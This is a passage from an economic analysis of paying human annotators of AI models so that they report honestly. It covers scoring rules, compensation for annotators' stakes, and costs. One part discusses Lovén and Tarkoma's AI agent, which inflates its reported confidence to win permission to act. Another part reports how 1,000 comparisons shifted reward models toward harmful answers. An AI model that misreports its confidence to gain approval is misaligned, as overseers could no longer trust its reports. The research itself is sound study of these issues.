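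Chen and colleagues suggest a simpler version, in which the company offers a single expert a percentage of the profit. This limits what the company can learn. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, a payment that keeps the recommendation honest can give a strict incentive to report the expected value of the recommended action honestly, but not anything else about its outcome. A developer that paid annotators this way could learn how useful an answer was likely to be overall, but the payment would give them no added reason to be honest about the chance of a particular harm.

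Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if the company consults several experts, it generally cannot let any of them profit from the project's failure, so they cannot bet against it as traders in a prediction market can. The company also cannot pay them according to how much they change its mind, and it ends up paying some whose information proves useless.

### Scoring a forecast against something else

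*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) gives a method that avoids both randomness and shares. The company holds its own evidence about an action and asks the experts to forecast that evidence instead of the action's outcome. It can then score the experts whatever it decides, so it can always take the action that looks best.

In the simulations, the evidence is a signal that is positive two thirds of the time if an action would succeed and one third of the time if it would fail. An expert who gives A a 0.5 chance of success should forecast a positive signal with probability 0.5. To present A as hopeless, she has to forecast one third, and the company can compare this with its signal about A even if it takes B. She expects to lose about 0.028 by doing so, compared with 0.25 if the company could observe A's outcome directly. The noisy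 signal cuts her incentive to report honestly to a ninth in this example, and the company would have to pay more to restore it.

A company without its own evidence can obtain some by giving one adviser a share of the result, or by using peer prediction to pay two people for their signals. Wang and Pfeiffer require that none of these people collude with the forecasters, and that the two people paid through peer prediction not collude with each other. The simulations tested only the version where the company has its own signal. In them, the learning agents performed nearly as well as an ideal reasoner with access to everyone's information.

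### Answers that no user ever sees

An annotator forecasting how users will rate two answers is in the same position as the adviser with two actions. Suppose half of users would find a detailed answer, A, helpful, and a tenth would find a vague answer, B, helpful. If the developer scores only the forecast for the answer that the trained model gives, an annotator who cares only about money can expect to earn the most by calling A useless. The developer then trains the model to be vague, so users never see A and her forecast for it is never tested against their ratings. A developer that sends only the winning answers to an expert for checking creates the same incentive.

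The 50-cent payment for matching a peer avoids this flaw because the developer compares every label with a peer's, whatever the model later does. The flaw appears when the developer instead compares labels with real outcomes, which are better evidence but exist only for answers the model gives.

Language models have an advantage over a company with a single decision to make because they already choose at random. Under the usual training objective, no answer that was possible at the start ends up with a probability of exactly zero. If the rewards equal the two forecasts, 0.5 and 0.1, and the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with the penalty weight τ at 0.1 the trained model gives B 1.8% of the time. The developer would have to multiply the score on B by about 56. With τ at 0.05, B appears about once in 3,000 answers. A model seldom writes the same long answer twice, so the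 developer would have to group answers into types, such as those that take a given position, and estimate how often each type occurs.

The problem is also smaller when many users ask the same question. If 300 people ask it and each has a 1% chance of seeing B, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them sees it. The developer can then score the forecast for B on one randomly chosen rating of B and divide by 0.95 instead of 0.01. This avoids enormous payments for common questions but not for rare ones, and the developer must still show some people an answer it thinks is worse.

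Giving annotators a share in the result carries over less well from the theory, because the theory's expert makes the recommendation alone, while an annotator may shift the model's behaviour by a single percentage point. If each annotator received $1 whenever a user found the answer helpful, a label that made A one percentage point more likely would raise her expected pay by 0.01 × 0.4 × $1, or 0.4 cents. By comparison, the peer-matching payment gives her a 20-cent incentive to be honest.

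All of this extrapolates from theory to annotation. The closest experiment with a learning system may be Wang and Pfeiffer's (2022) *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, which used decision scoring rules to train simulated agents. In a contextual bandit problem, a system repeatedly picks an action to suit the circumstances and sees only the result of that action. The agents learned to maximise their scores and had no other stake in the decision.

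### Why the same cure fails for a stake

The adviser called A hopeless because she wanted an easy forecast, not because she preferred B. She would have been content with A if the company had scored both actions. An annotator with a stake wants the model to give B even when the payment is perfectly fair. Chen and colleagues assume that their experts have no preferences over actions. They contrast this with Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which studies experts with a direct interest in the decision and describes payments that cancel that interest.

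If she would pay w dollars to have B chosen, her expected gain under Chen and colleagues' rule is

Σ S(a) + w × R(B).

Dividing by the probabilities removes them from the first term, her pay. The second term is what she gets from the decision itself. The developer doesn't pay this term, so cannot divide it by anything, and her report still changes R(B).

Suppose again that an annotator's true forecasts are 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, with the 99% and 1% rule and scores in dollars. Her cheapest way to make B the likely winner is to report 0.30 for A and slightly more for B. This lowers her expected pay from −0.34 to −0.42, so the lie costs her 8 cents and raises B's chance of winning from 1% to 99%. She lies if her stake in B winning is above about 8 cents. In general, the cheapest lie costs half the square of the gap between the two probabilities. If her forecasts were 0.50 for A and 0.45 for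 B, it would cost her an eighth of a cent. An annotator among hundreds has much less influence and would need a larger stake to lie.

More randomness would weaken her influence. If the developer gave the answer with the higher forecast only 75% of the time, her lie would raise B's chance of being given from 25% to 75%, and she would need a stake of 16 cents for the lie to be worthwhile. But a quarter of users would then get the answer the developer considers worse. At 50–50 she would have no influence and so no reason to lie, but her forecasts would be useless to the developer.

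A share in the result works against a stake, because the annotator loses money when the model does badly. If she alone decided which answer the model gave and held one share that paid $1 for a helpful answer, choosing B would cost her 40 cents on average, and a stake worth less than that would not sway her. Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule that no expert may profit from failure restricts only what the company pays. But an annotator who wants the model to favour her political side may already gain when the developer fails to make the model even-handed, even if the developer never sold her a bet against that aim.

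## How much would it take to make an interested annotator truthful?

No payment will make an annotator completely honest if the developer ignores what she wants from the trained model. If the developer knows exactly what she stands to gain, it can make her completely honest for very little money by deducting that amount from her pay. Craig Boutilier worked out this theory in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. Most of the difficulty arises when the developer has only a rough idea of what she wants.

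### A forecast that decides whether a model ships

Suppose a developer has a new version of its model, A, and asks one annotator, the evaluator, how likely A is to succeed. It ships A if her forecast is at least 0.5 and keeps the old version otherwise. She believes that A has a 0.4 chance of success. Shipping A would be worth $400 to her whether or not it succeeds, perhaps because she likes its politics. The developer tests A on a panel of users whether or not it ships A, so it can always score her forecast. Boutilier makes the same assumption, which sets aside the problem of unobserved outcomes.

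The developer pays her by the quadratic rule with weight b, so a forecast that differs from her belief by d costs her b × d² on average. To get A shipped, she only has to report 0.5, which is 0.1 away from her belief. That costs her b × 0.1², or b/100, and gains her $400, so she tells the truth only if b is at least $40,000.

Even that weight works only for beliefs of 0.4 or lower. If she believed 0.45, the developer would need a weight of $160,000, and at 0.49 it would need $4 million. No weight makes her truthful at every belief, because she gains the full $400 once her forecast reaches 0.5, while the expected pay she gives up to get there shrinks to zero as her belief approaches 0.5. At any weight b, she lies if her belief is below 0.5 by less than √(400/b).

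The $40,000 is so large partly because the penalty for a small lie is small under quadratic pay. The developer could instead offer a simple bet, in which the annotator says whether A is more likely to succeed than fail and receives K dollars if she is right. If she believes A has a 0.4 chance of success, she expects 0.6K from the truth and 0.4K from the lie, so K = $2,000 is enough to keep her honest. But the developer learns only whether her belief is above or below 0.5, and she will still lie on close calls, as with any yes-or-no label.

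### Taking the stake out of her pay

Boutilier defines the annotator's net score as her payment plus her stake, which is the value to her of the decision that her forecast leads to. She chooses her forecast based on the net score, but the developer controls only the payment, so the developer should design the payment to make the net score a proper scoring rule. Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule.

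In the example, the developer pays the quadratic score and deducts $400 whenever it ships A. The deduction cancels her stake, so her net score is the quadratic score alone, and the weight b can be small. Suppose b is $100 and she believes 0.4. If she reports 0.4, A doesn't ship and she expects $76. If she reports 0.5, she expects a score of $75, loses $400 to the deduction and gains $400 from seeing A ship, for a net of $75. Reporting her true belief is better by $1. If her belief were 0.499, reporting it would still be better than reporting 0.5, but only by a hundredth of a cent.

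Boutilier proves that every payment that keeps her honest has this form:

payment = a proper score for the forecast − her value for the decision taken.

If the payment has this form, the stake cancels and only the proper score remains. Conversely, if some payment makes honesty best for her whatever she believes, then that payment plus her stake is a proper score by definition, so the payment is a proper score minus her stake. The developer can choose the proper score, including its size, but not the deduction. Lovén and Tarkoma reach the same conclusion for a developer that can also choose any rule for approving A. In every arrangement that makes honesty best, her payment is reduced by exactly the value of approval to her when A is approved.

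The stake can also depend on the outcome. In the 2012 version of *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, a division head gains influence if her company develops a product but loses influence if the product never appears. The developer then deducts her gain when the product succeeds and refunds her loss when it fails.

### Getting her to take part

The deduction might also lead an evaluator to decline to give a forecast. If she believes that A has a 0.8 chance, she expects a score of $84 and a deduction of $400, so she would have to pay the developer $316 on average.

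Boutilier sets out two conditions a payment may have to meet. Under weak participation, an honest expert never expects to pay the developer. Under strong participation, taking part never leaves her worse off than staying out, even if the developer would have chosen her favourite option without her. The strong condition matters when she suspects the developer would ship A without her advice. At a belief of 0.4, she earns $76 for an honest forecast that stops A, but $400 if she says nothing and A ships.

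A fixed fee of $325 meets both conditions here. Her net score is lowest when she believes 0.5, where it is $325 + $75 = $400, the same as she would get if A shipped without her. She expects $401 in cash if she honestly says 0.4 and A stays back, and $9 if she honestly says 0.8 and A ships. In effect, the developer pays her $400 to accept a decision she dislikes.

Boutilier shows that, under strong participation, the developer may have to pay the annotator as much as her largest utility gap, the most that two decisions can differ in value to her when the outcome is the same. In the example that is $400. The cheapest such payment makes up the difference in value to her between her favourite decision and the one the developer takes, so she gets $400 if the developer holds A back and nothing if it ships A. She is then equally well off lying or telling the truth, so the developer has to add at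 least a small payment for accuracy.

The cost falls sharply if the annotator wants roughly what the developer wants. Suppose she gains $400 if A ships and succeeds but loses $300 if it ships and fails, because her name is on the forecast. If she thinks A will succeed with probability p, shipping is worth 700p − 300 dollars to her, so she wants A to ship only when p is above 0.43. She and the developer disagree only when p is between 0.43 and 0.5, and in that range the developer has to pay her at most $50 on average.

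Boutilier therefore advises asking experts who share the decision maker's interests, who have little at stake compared with the decision maker, or whom the decision maker can require to give a forecast. He thinks companies often satisfy these conditions, since employees' incentives usually match their employer's reasonably well and outside consultants seldom care much which option wins. Annotators resemble these consultants when they judge whether code runs, but many will care a good deal about questions on abortion or a war, and a developer can't require a contractor to accept a $400 deduction.

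### When the developer misjudges the stake

If the evaluator's stake is really $450 and the developer deducts $400, she still gains $50 when A ships. She will exaggerate if b × d² is less than $50, where d is the distance from her belief to 0.5. The largest lie she will tell is therefore

d = √(50/b).

With b at $2,500, this distance is 0.14, so she says 0.5 whenever her belief is between 0.36 and 0.5. With b at $10,000, it is 0.07. If her stake is only $350, the developer deducts too much, and she gains $50 when A doesn't ship. With b at $2,500, she then says slightly less than 0.5 whenever her belief is between 0.5 and 0.64.

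Boutilier derives a general version of this bound. Suppose that the developer knows the value of each decision to her only to within a range δ dollars wide, and that a lie of size d costs her at least (m/2)d², where m measures how sharply the scoring rule curves. The worst case is that the developer underestimates the value of one decision by δ and overestimates the value of the other by δ. She can then gain at most 2δ by lying, so she tells no lie for which (m/2)d² is more than 2δ. Rearranging gives

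d ≤ √(4δ/m).

If the developer takes every estimate from the same point in its range, such as the middle, the two errors together can't exceed δ, and the bound falls to √(2δ/m). The quadratic rule has m = 2b, so with δ = $50 and b = $2,500 the smaller bound is again 0.14. Because the bound is a square root, halving the largest lie takes four times the weight.

These lies are less harmful than their size suggests, because they change the decision only when her belief is near the threshold, where the two options are worth nearly the same to the developer. Suppose A is worth $2,000 more to the developer than the old version if it succeeds and $2,000 less if it fails, and her belief is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The developer then gains $500 on average from an honest forecast, compared with deciding without one. With b at $2,500, her lies reduce this gain by $320 if the developer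 ignores her stake and by $40 if it misjudges the stake by $50, so a rough estimate of her stake is much better than none.

The developer can do better still by concentrating the penalty near the decision thresholds, and Boutilier suggests scoring rules that curve most sharply there. The extreme case is the bet from earlier, where the penalty for a lie is proportional to the distance between the annotator's belief and 0.5, rather than to the square of that distance. With a prize of $2,500 and the $400 deduction, a leftover stake of $50 gets her to lie only if her belief is within 0.01 of 0.5, instead of 0.14. Boutilier also gives a tighter bound for scoring rules that penalize lies in proportion to their size at every belief, but no such rule exists, because her expected pay, plotted against her belief, would need a kink at every point, and a convex curve can't have that many. A single yes-or-no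 decision needs a kink only at the threshold, which is possible.

### Why the developer can't just ask

The developer could ask the evaluator how much she would gain if A ships, but she has reason to lie about that too. If the developer promises to compensate her whenever A doesn't ship, she benefits from overstating her stake. If she claims $1,000 when seeing A ship is worth only $400 to her, she would rather it didn't ship and she received the $1,000. She then forecasts slightly below 0.5 even if she thinks A has a 0.6 chance. Her false claim costs the developer money and distorts the forecast. People with no stake could also claim to have one.

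If the developer instead pays a fixed fee and deducts the annotator's reported stake when A ships, she gains by understating it. If she claims zero, she avoids the deduction, and the developer is back to paying for accuracy alone. Boutilier reports preliminary work with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a decision maker who always takes the option that looks best can't, in general, get honest answers about both the stake and the forecast.

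The developer therefore has to estimate stakes from other evidence. Boutilier thinks this is realistic inside a company, where a chief strategy officer has a rough idea of what a division head would gain from a new product. A developer knows much less about a contractor hired through a labelling platform, and asking about her politics may be intrusive or, in some places, illegal.

### Hiding the threshold

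A developer that doesn't know an evaluator's stake could keep its decision rule secret, so that she doesn't know what forecast she needs. Boutilier argues that this weakens her reason to lie without removing it. Suppose she thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Each point she adds to her forecast within that range raises the chance that A ships by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $10 to her. Her expected gain now rises smoothly with her forecast, so she inflates her forecast by g/(2b), where g is now $1,000.

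With b at $40,000 she adds 1.25 points to her report, which is clearly better than with a public threshold, where she reports any belief between 0.4 and 0.5 as 0.5. With b at $2,500 she adds 20 points, saying 0.6 when she believes 0.4, and raises the chance that A ships from 25% to 75%. Keeping the threshold secret helps a lot only if the developer already pays heavily for accuracy. It would also be hard to keep secret over thousands of decisions, since she could learn it by watching which versions ship.

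The compensation rule doesn't require the developer to reveal its threshold either. The developer can announce how it will score the annotator's forecast and promise to deduct her stake in whatever decision it makes. She needs to learn only what that decision was.

Making the decision partly at random has a similar effect to secrecy. Boutilier remarks that randomness combined with a sharply curved score could make honesty the annotator's best choice without any deduction, but he leaves the analysis for later. Lovén and Tarkoma contradict him, at least for the usual smooth scores. They show that without a deduction, her forecast stays honest at every belief only if it has no effect on the chance of approval, which makes it useless for deciding.

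### Several people with stakes

Boutilier's rule is for one expert, and he finds several experts much harder to handle. In a market where people forecast in turn, each forecaster in effect pays the previous one's score, so the organiser pays only for the last forecast. But a stake in the outcome can keep a forecaster from correcting the forecast. Suppose the current forecast is 0.6, so A will ship, and the next evaluator thinks the probability is 0.3. With b at $2,500, correcting the forecast earns her 2,500 × 0.3², or $225 on average. But the correction would stop A and lose her $400, so she leaves the forecast alone.

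The developer could compensate each expert whose decision someone else overturns, but Boutilier finds no way to stop the total from growing in proportion to the number of experts. If each expert instead passes on the payment after the deduction for her stake, she may lie to raise that payment when she expects a later expert to overturn the decision she brings about, because she would then not get the benefit that the deduction was meant to cancel. Boutilier suggests asking the people with the largest stakes first, since the others are then easier to persuade to take part.

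Many annotators usually contribute to one trained model. If 100 annotators each valued A's release at $400, fully compensating them whenever A wasn't released would cost $40,000. The rule compensates each annotator for the entire decision, even though her label may change the chance of release by only a percentage point, which is worth $4 to her.

### Letting her exaggerate and moving the bar

Lovén and Tarkoma give up on honest forecasts and try to get the right decisions without them. They consider an AI agent that values permission to act and reports how confident it is that an action will succeed. The developer can't deduct money from a model whose reward was fixed earlier in training, but it can choose how much confidence to require before it allows an action. The same reasoning applies to the evaluator.

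The developer sets the bar at the forecast where exaggerating costs exactly what approval is worth to someone who believes 0.5. With quadratic pay, that bar is

0.5 + √(400/b).

With b at $2,500, the developer ships A only if the forecast is at least 0.9. An evaluator who believes 0.5 would lose 2,500 × 0.4² = $400 by claiming 0.9, the same amount she gains if A ships. Anyone who believes less would lose more than $400, so she tells the truth and A doesn't ship. If her belief is between 0.5 and 0.9, she would lose less than $400, so she claims 0.9 and A ships. The developer therefore makes the same decisions it would have made with honest forecasts, without needing to know how common each belief is. The weight is a sixteenth of what it would take to get an honest forecast from someone who believed 0.4.

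The developer can also get the same decisions without a sudden cut-off at 0.9, by shipping A with a probability that rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.7 to one at 0.9. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no gentler slope works, since it would leave some evaluators who believe slightly more than 0.5 short of full approval. A rule without a jump could be useful in training, where a model's behaviour tends to change gradually with its reward.

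If the weight b is below $1,600, the bar would have to be above 1. Even claiming certainty would cost an evaluator who believes 0.5 less than the $400 that shipping is worth to her, so no bar can keep out everyone who should fail. The developer can still separate good versions from bad ones by making approval less valuable. If b is $1,000, it can ship A with a probability of 62.5% when she claims certainty, and never otherwise. Approval is then worth $250 to her on average, exactly what the lie costs someone who believes 0.5. But the developer fails to ship a good version three times in eight.

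Setting the bar requires knowing the stake, as setting the deduction does. The table shows what happens when the developer assumes a stake of $400, with b at $2,500, but evaluators' actual stakes differ. The last two columns give the lowest belief at which A ships, which should be 0.50 in every row.

| Evaluator's real stake in A shipping | Bar at 0.9, no deduction | Bar at 0.5, $400 deduction |
|---|---|---|
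| −$100 (she wants A to fail) | never ships | 0.95 |
| $0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $100 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| $400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $450 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| $900 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

When all evaluators want A to ship, moving the bar is at least as accurate as deducting $400, and usually more so. An extra $50 of stake shifts the cut-off by two points if the bar is moved, compared with 14 under the deduction. This is because an evaluator on the edge of claiming 0.9 is already exaggerating by 40 points, and at that distance each further point costs her about $20. After a deduction, her first few points of exaggeration cost almost nothing.

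Neither method works well when evaluators have different stakes. An evaluator with no stake who honestly says 0.85 falls short of the higher bar, although the developer should ship A on her advice. One who opposes A can block it by saying slightly less than 0.9, even if she is certain that it will succeed. A developer with a single bar ends up relying mainly on people whose stake in A has the size and direction it assumed. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the bar is only as accurate as the developer's estimate of how much approval matters to the evaluator compared with accuracy. A developer may be able to estimate this for an AI agent that it trained, but it would have to estimate it separately for each annotator.

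Inflated forecasts are also a problem if anyone uses the number itself. With the bar at 0.9, everyone whose true belief is between 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same forecast, so the developer can't tell a marginal version from a good one. Lovén and Tarkoma warn that when a group of forecasters all inflate, averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the inflation. Reward models learn directly from annotators' reports, so probabilities raised to pass a bar would teach them the wrong thing. The method is better suited to a single decision about whether to ship than to producing training labels.

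### Is the whole truth worth buying?

A developer may do better to pay for less than complete honesty, even when it can buy complete honesty. Krishna and Morgan (2008), in *Contracting for information under imperfect commitment*, study a decision maker who can promise to pay an informed agent for advice but keeps the final decision. They find that the best contract never gets the agent to reveal everything he knows, even though some contracts would. It also never pays for imprecise information.

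The shipping example shows that paying for full honesty can cost the developer more than it saves. Suppose the evaluator's stake is exactly $400 and, as before, A gains the developer $2,000 if it succeeds and loses $2,000 if it fails. If she believes A has a 0.45 chance of success, shipping it would lose the developer $200 on average, but paying her enough to report that belief would cost $400. The developer would lose less by letting her misreport and shipping A.

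Paying to stop A is worthwhile only when her belief is below 0.4, where shipping would lose more than $400. So the developer should ask only whether it is, and pay her $400 when she says yes, plus a little for accuracy. If every belief is equally likely, the developer gains $320 on average before the small accuracy payment, compared with $300 for complete honesty. The best contract in Krishna and Morgan's 2004 working paper is similarly split, fully aligning the agent's interests with the decision maker's in one range of circumstances and leaving them unaligned in the rest.

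How much the developer saves by settling for less than the truth depends on how much it has at risk. In the example, the saving is the square of the evaluator's stake divided by four times the amount the developer stands to gain or lose. If that amount were $200,000 rather than $2,000, the developer would save 20 cents by ignoring close calls, so it might as well pay for complete honesty. If the evaluator's stake were above $2,000, the developer shouldn't pay for her honesty at all, because stopping A would always cost more than shipping it.

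Krishna and Morgan find that contracts for advice help most when the two sides' interests differ moderately. Presumably an agent who nearly agrees with the decision maker gives good advice without much payment, while one who strongly disagrees would have to be paid more than their honesty is worth. This is a problem for annotation because the people a developer has most reason to distrust are also the least worth paying to be honest.

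## Could a developer afford to pay that much?

In the shipping example, one evaluator had $400 at stake in a single decision. Most annotation is different, because a large project has thousands of annotators and each one changes the model only slightly. A lie is therefore worth very little to an annotator who cares only about her own life, but it can be worth a lot to one who cares about everyone who will use the model. An annotator still lies when her influence times her stake exceeds the pay gap, so the cost of preventing this depends mainly on how many people the model reaches and how much she cares about them.

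### How far one annotator moves the model

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study models trained on everyone's pooled labels, with no record of who gave them. Averaged over the questions users ask, such a model affects people exactly as if it picked an annotator at random for each question and followed her choice. An annotator's influence is therefore her share of the labels. In one of their datasets, which has 2,387 annotators, an equal share is 0.04%, compared with about 2.5% for each of InstructGPT's contractors.

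The result assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of a fixed set of features of the answers, and that users ask the same mix of questions that the annotators saw. It also assumes that annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

That last assumption gives annotators a way to exaggerate. An annotator whose mild preference for A would lead her to pick it 60% of the time can pull the model further towards A by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the more she overstates the strength of her preferences, the better she likes the resulting model. Paying her for matching a peer can make this worse. If her peers also pick A 60% of the time, she matches them 52% of the time by choosing as they do and 60% of the time by always picking A.

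The incentive to exaggerate disappears when annotators always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, because they cannot favor it any more strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that truthful labeling is then each annotator's best choice, even without payment. But "truthful" here means reporting what she wants the model to do. If a developer instead asks which answer is more accurate or even-handed, the result does not guarantee truthful labels, because an annotator may want the model to give the less accurate one.

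Her influence can also be much larger or smaller than her share of the labels. The averaging result applies to a model that gives answers in the proportions the labels imply, but developers often optimise harder than that. In the earlier two-answer example, where the penalty weight τ is 0.1, her influence is ten times her share if the pool splits evenly. If it splits 70–30, her influence is about a hundredth of her share, because the model already gives the majority's answer almost every time.

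Her influence also depends on the subject of her labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive the effect of giving one label slightly more weight, and it is greater for kinds of question that the rest of the data seldom covers. If 100,000 of 10 million labels concern politics and she supplies 1,000 of those, her influence on political answers is about 1%, although she supplied only 0.01% of all the labels.

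*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) gives some idea of how much a small set of labels can do when it isn't mixed with others. It fitted reward models to 1,000 comparisons about medical or financial advice. In each of eight subjects, from careers to computer security, the reward models scored the harmful answer higher in 55% to 100% of test pairs. A version of Meta's Llama model trained on the comparisons by DPO shifted less. It gave the harmful answer the higher probability in 43% to 80% of pairs, compared with 13% to 47% before training. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, stayed at or below 49% in every subject.

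The fine-tuning data consisted only of the 1,000 comparisons, and the test pairs were about harm rather than political slant, so the experiment doesn't show what share of labels would shift a model's politics. It does suggest that annotators who influence a model on one subject can also influence it on others. One annotator could easily supply 1,000 labels, and a developer that fine-tunes on a small, specialised set gives each annotator far more influence than the size of its total workforce would suggest.

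### Private interest and concern for others

Some annotators have a direct financial interest in the model doing badly. Mercor, Surge and similar companies hire lawyers, investment bankers and journalists to train models for AI developers. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, the people they hire include underemployed writers and people facing layoffs. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on what doctors and lawyers earn from this work, points out that every error an expert finds makes the model slightly better at doing the work without her. It cites a Tufts University index that estimates 57% of American writers' jobs are at risk.

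Suppose a writer would lose $100,000 of future income if the model replaced her, and her false labels reduce the chance of that in proportion to her influence. If she supplies 1,000 of 10 million labels, her influence is 0.01%, so lying on all of them is worth $10 to her. Lying would cost her $200 at the running example's pay gap of $0.20 a label. The $10 is probably too high, since another developer's model might replace her anyway. Private interest matters more when a few specialists supply all the labels on their subject. If she were one of 20 lawyers who shared the legal labels equally, her influence would be 5%, and the same $100,000 would make lying worth $5,000.

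Her concern for colleagues could easily outweigh her private interest. If 100,000 writers each stood to lose $100,000 and she gave their losses 1% of the weight she gives her own, her stake would be $100 million. With an influence of 0.01%, lying would then be worth $10,000 to her, a thousand times what it would be worth if she counted only her own loss.

Economists have long noticed the same thing about elections. A single vote almost never decides a national election, so it is hard to see why anyone votes for personal gain. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, argue that voting makes sense for people who care about others. In their model a person gains from voting when

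p × (B_self + α × N × B_soc) > c,

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B_self is what the result is worth to her personally, N is the number of people it affects, B_soc is the average benefit she thinks each of them would get, α is the weight she gives to a stranger's benefit compared with her own, and c is the cost of voting.

They give the example of a close election with a million voters, in which one vote has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of deciding the result. If the result is worth $10,000 to a voter personally, her vote is worth about 8 cents to her. If she thinks her candidate would make every citizen $10 better off, and a third of citizens vote, her vote is worth $250 on average to her fellow citizens. If she values their benefit at 10% of her own, she should vote as long as it costs her less than $25.

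The $250 does not depend on the size of the country, because in a country twice as large, her vote is half as likely to decide the election, but twice as many people benefit if it does. Edlin and colleagues conclude that a rational voter in a large election will choose the candidate she thinks is best for society, or for a large group she cares about, because her private interest in the result is negligible by comparison.

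They support this with the 2001 British Election Study, in which 66% of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups people care about, such as pensioners, and 25% thought it was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families. They also note that some people vote strategically, which suggests these voters care about changing the result. But they acknowledge that psychological explanations, such as publicity and encouragement from other people, could account for turnout just as well.

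The benefit in this argument is whatever the voter believes it to be. Edlin and colleagues remark that people tend to think that what suits them will suit others, and their voter does not change her mind when most people disagree. An annotator can reason the same way. If she believes that most users are misinformed about abortion, she may think that a model with her views would do them good, and that a false label matters little by comparison.

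The voting argument applies even more strongly to annotation, because a model can have far more users than annotators. Each voter in the example votes on behalf of three citizens, but if 10,000 annotators train a model with 1 billion users, each annotator labels on behalf of 100,000 people. Annotators also don't need a close contest to have an effect, at least when the model follows the labels in proportion, because each label then moves the model a little.

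### What it would cost to outweigh a public-spirited stake

The following case, whose inputs are all assumptions, shows how large the numbers can get. The model has 1 billion users, and an annotator believes that switching it from always giving the answer she opposes to always giving the one she favours would be worth $0.10 to each user, or $100 million in total. She supplies 1,000 of the 10 million labels on the contested questions, and the model gives each answer in proportion to its share of the labels. As in the running example, she earns $0.50 for matching a peer, and honest labels match 70% of the time.

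If she flips all 1,000 of her labels, the model moves a ten-thousandth of the way, which she thinks is worth $10,000 to its users. The lies cost her 1,000 × $0.20, or $200, in expected pay. If she values a dollar of benefit to strangers at 1 cent, lying is worth $100 to her and she tells the truth. At 10 cents, it is worth $1,000 and she lies, giving up $200 of the $350 she could have earned honestly. How many people would do that is an empirical question.

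To make honesty worthwhile for her, the developer has to raise the pay gap from $200 to $1,000 by paying $2.50 for a match instead of $0.50. It can't tell which annotators have her stake, and asking them would invite false answers, as with Boutilier's evaluator, so it has to pay everyone the higher rate. An honest label then earns $1.75 on average instead of $0.35, and the total for 10 million labels rises from $3.5 million to $17.5 million.

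Hiring more annotators doesn't reduce this total. Let V be the value of the full shift to all users, L the number of labels, m the payment for a match and a the rate at which honest labels agree. One false label is worth αV/L to her, and it costs her (2a − 1)m in expected pay. The developer therefore needs m to be at least αV/((2a − 1)L). Each of the L honest labels costs it am on average, so the total is

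a/(2a − 1) × αV.

The total a developer must pay does not depend on the number of labels. If the developer buys twice as many, each has half the influence and needs only half the payment. The total is 1.75 times αV at 70% agreement and three times αV at 60%, so contested questions cost more per dollar of stake. The table gives the total at 70% agreement. Ordinary pay is already enough where that total is below $3.5 million.

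| Value of a full shift to each of 1 billion users | Strangers weighted at 1% | Strangers weighted at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $1.75 million | $17.5 million |
| $1 | $17.5 million | $175 million |
| $10 | $175 million | $1.75 billion |

The bottom right figure uses the values from the voting example, where a better government was worth $10 to each citizen and the voter weighted strangers at 10%. Few people would claim that one chatbot answer matters as much as who runs the country, but a model's answers touch many disputes. If annotators felt as strongly about 50 issues as about the one in the worked case, and each issue had its own labels, the developer would have to pay 50 times $17.5 million, or $875 million. Optimising hard also raises the cost. On an evenly divided question with τ at 0.1, each label has ten times the influence, so the cost rises from $17.5 million to $175 million.

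The developer may not want to spend even the extra $14 million in the worked case. Suppose the annotator believes the slant helps users, but it would actually harm each of them by $0.10. If 1% of the labels are false and all push the same way, the model moves 1% of the way to the full slant and users lose $1 million in total. The pay rise would cost 14 times the harm it prevented. It is worth paying for only if the false labels on one side outnumber those on the other by more than 14% of all labels. Complete honesty can cost more than it is worth, as in Krishna and Morgan's contracts for advice.

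The totals also assume that the other annotators are honest, and even a small bloc that always reports one answer would raise them.

### How this compares with what developers pay

The running example's payments are roughly in line with ordinary wages. An annotator who judges one pair of answers a minute and earns an average of $0.35 for each honest label makes $21 an hour. Mercor's figures for the industry, reported by Dagens PS, are $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $31 for the average AI trainer. According to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*, 2025 figures from the payroll company Deel show 30% of AI trainers earning $15 to $20 an hour for annotation work and 6% earning more than $100.

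After the fivefold rise, the annotator would earn $105 an hour. Mercor says it pays the doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists in its network an average of $111 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. So developers already pay rates like this, but for people who can do difficult work. In the worked case they would pay $105 an hour for a judgement that someone on $21 an hour could make, only because a few annotators might care about the answer.

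A major developer could easily afford the $17.5 million in the worked case. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article from a recruitment company, cites a TIME investigation that put each major developer's spending on human training data at roughly $1 billion a year. That figure is second-hand, but it is plausible given Mercor's claim that it pays out more than $4 million a day. The $17.5 million would be less than 2% of a $1 billion budget, or about four and a half days of Mercor's payments. The $875 million for 50 issues would take up almost 90% of that budget, leaving little for code, medicine or mathematics, where developers presumably get more for their money.

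These budgets also mostly buy time and skill. A high wage, like a fixed price per label, encourages honesty only when a false label makes the annotator more likely to lose the work. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, relaying an investigation by Rest of World, reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier can withhold accrued pay and close accounts without notice. Suppose an annotator expects to earn $20,000 more from a platform over the next year than she could elsewhere. A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of losing her account then costs her $200 on average, as much as the pay gap in the worked case, and costs the developer nothing extra.

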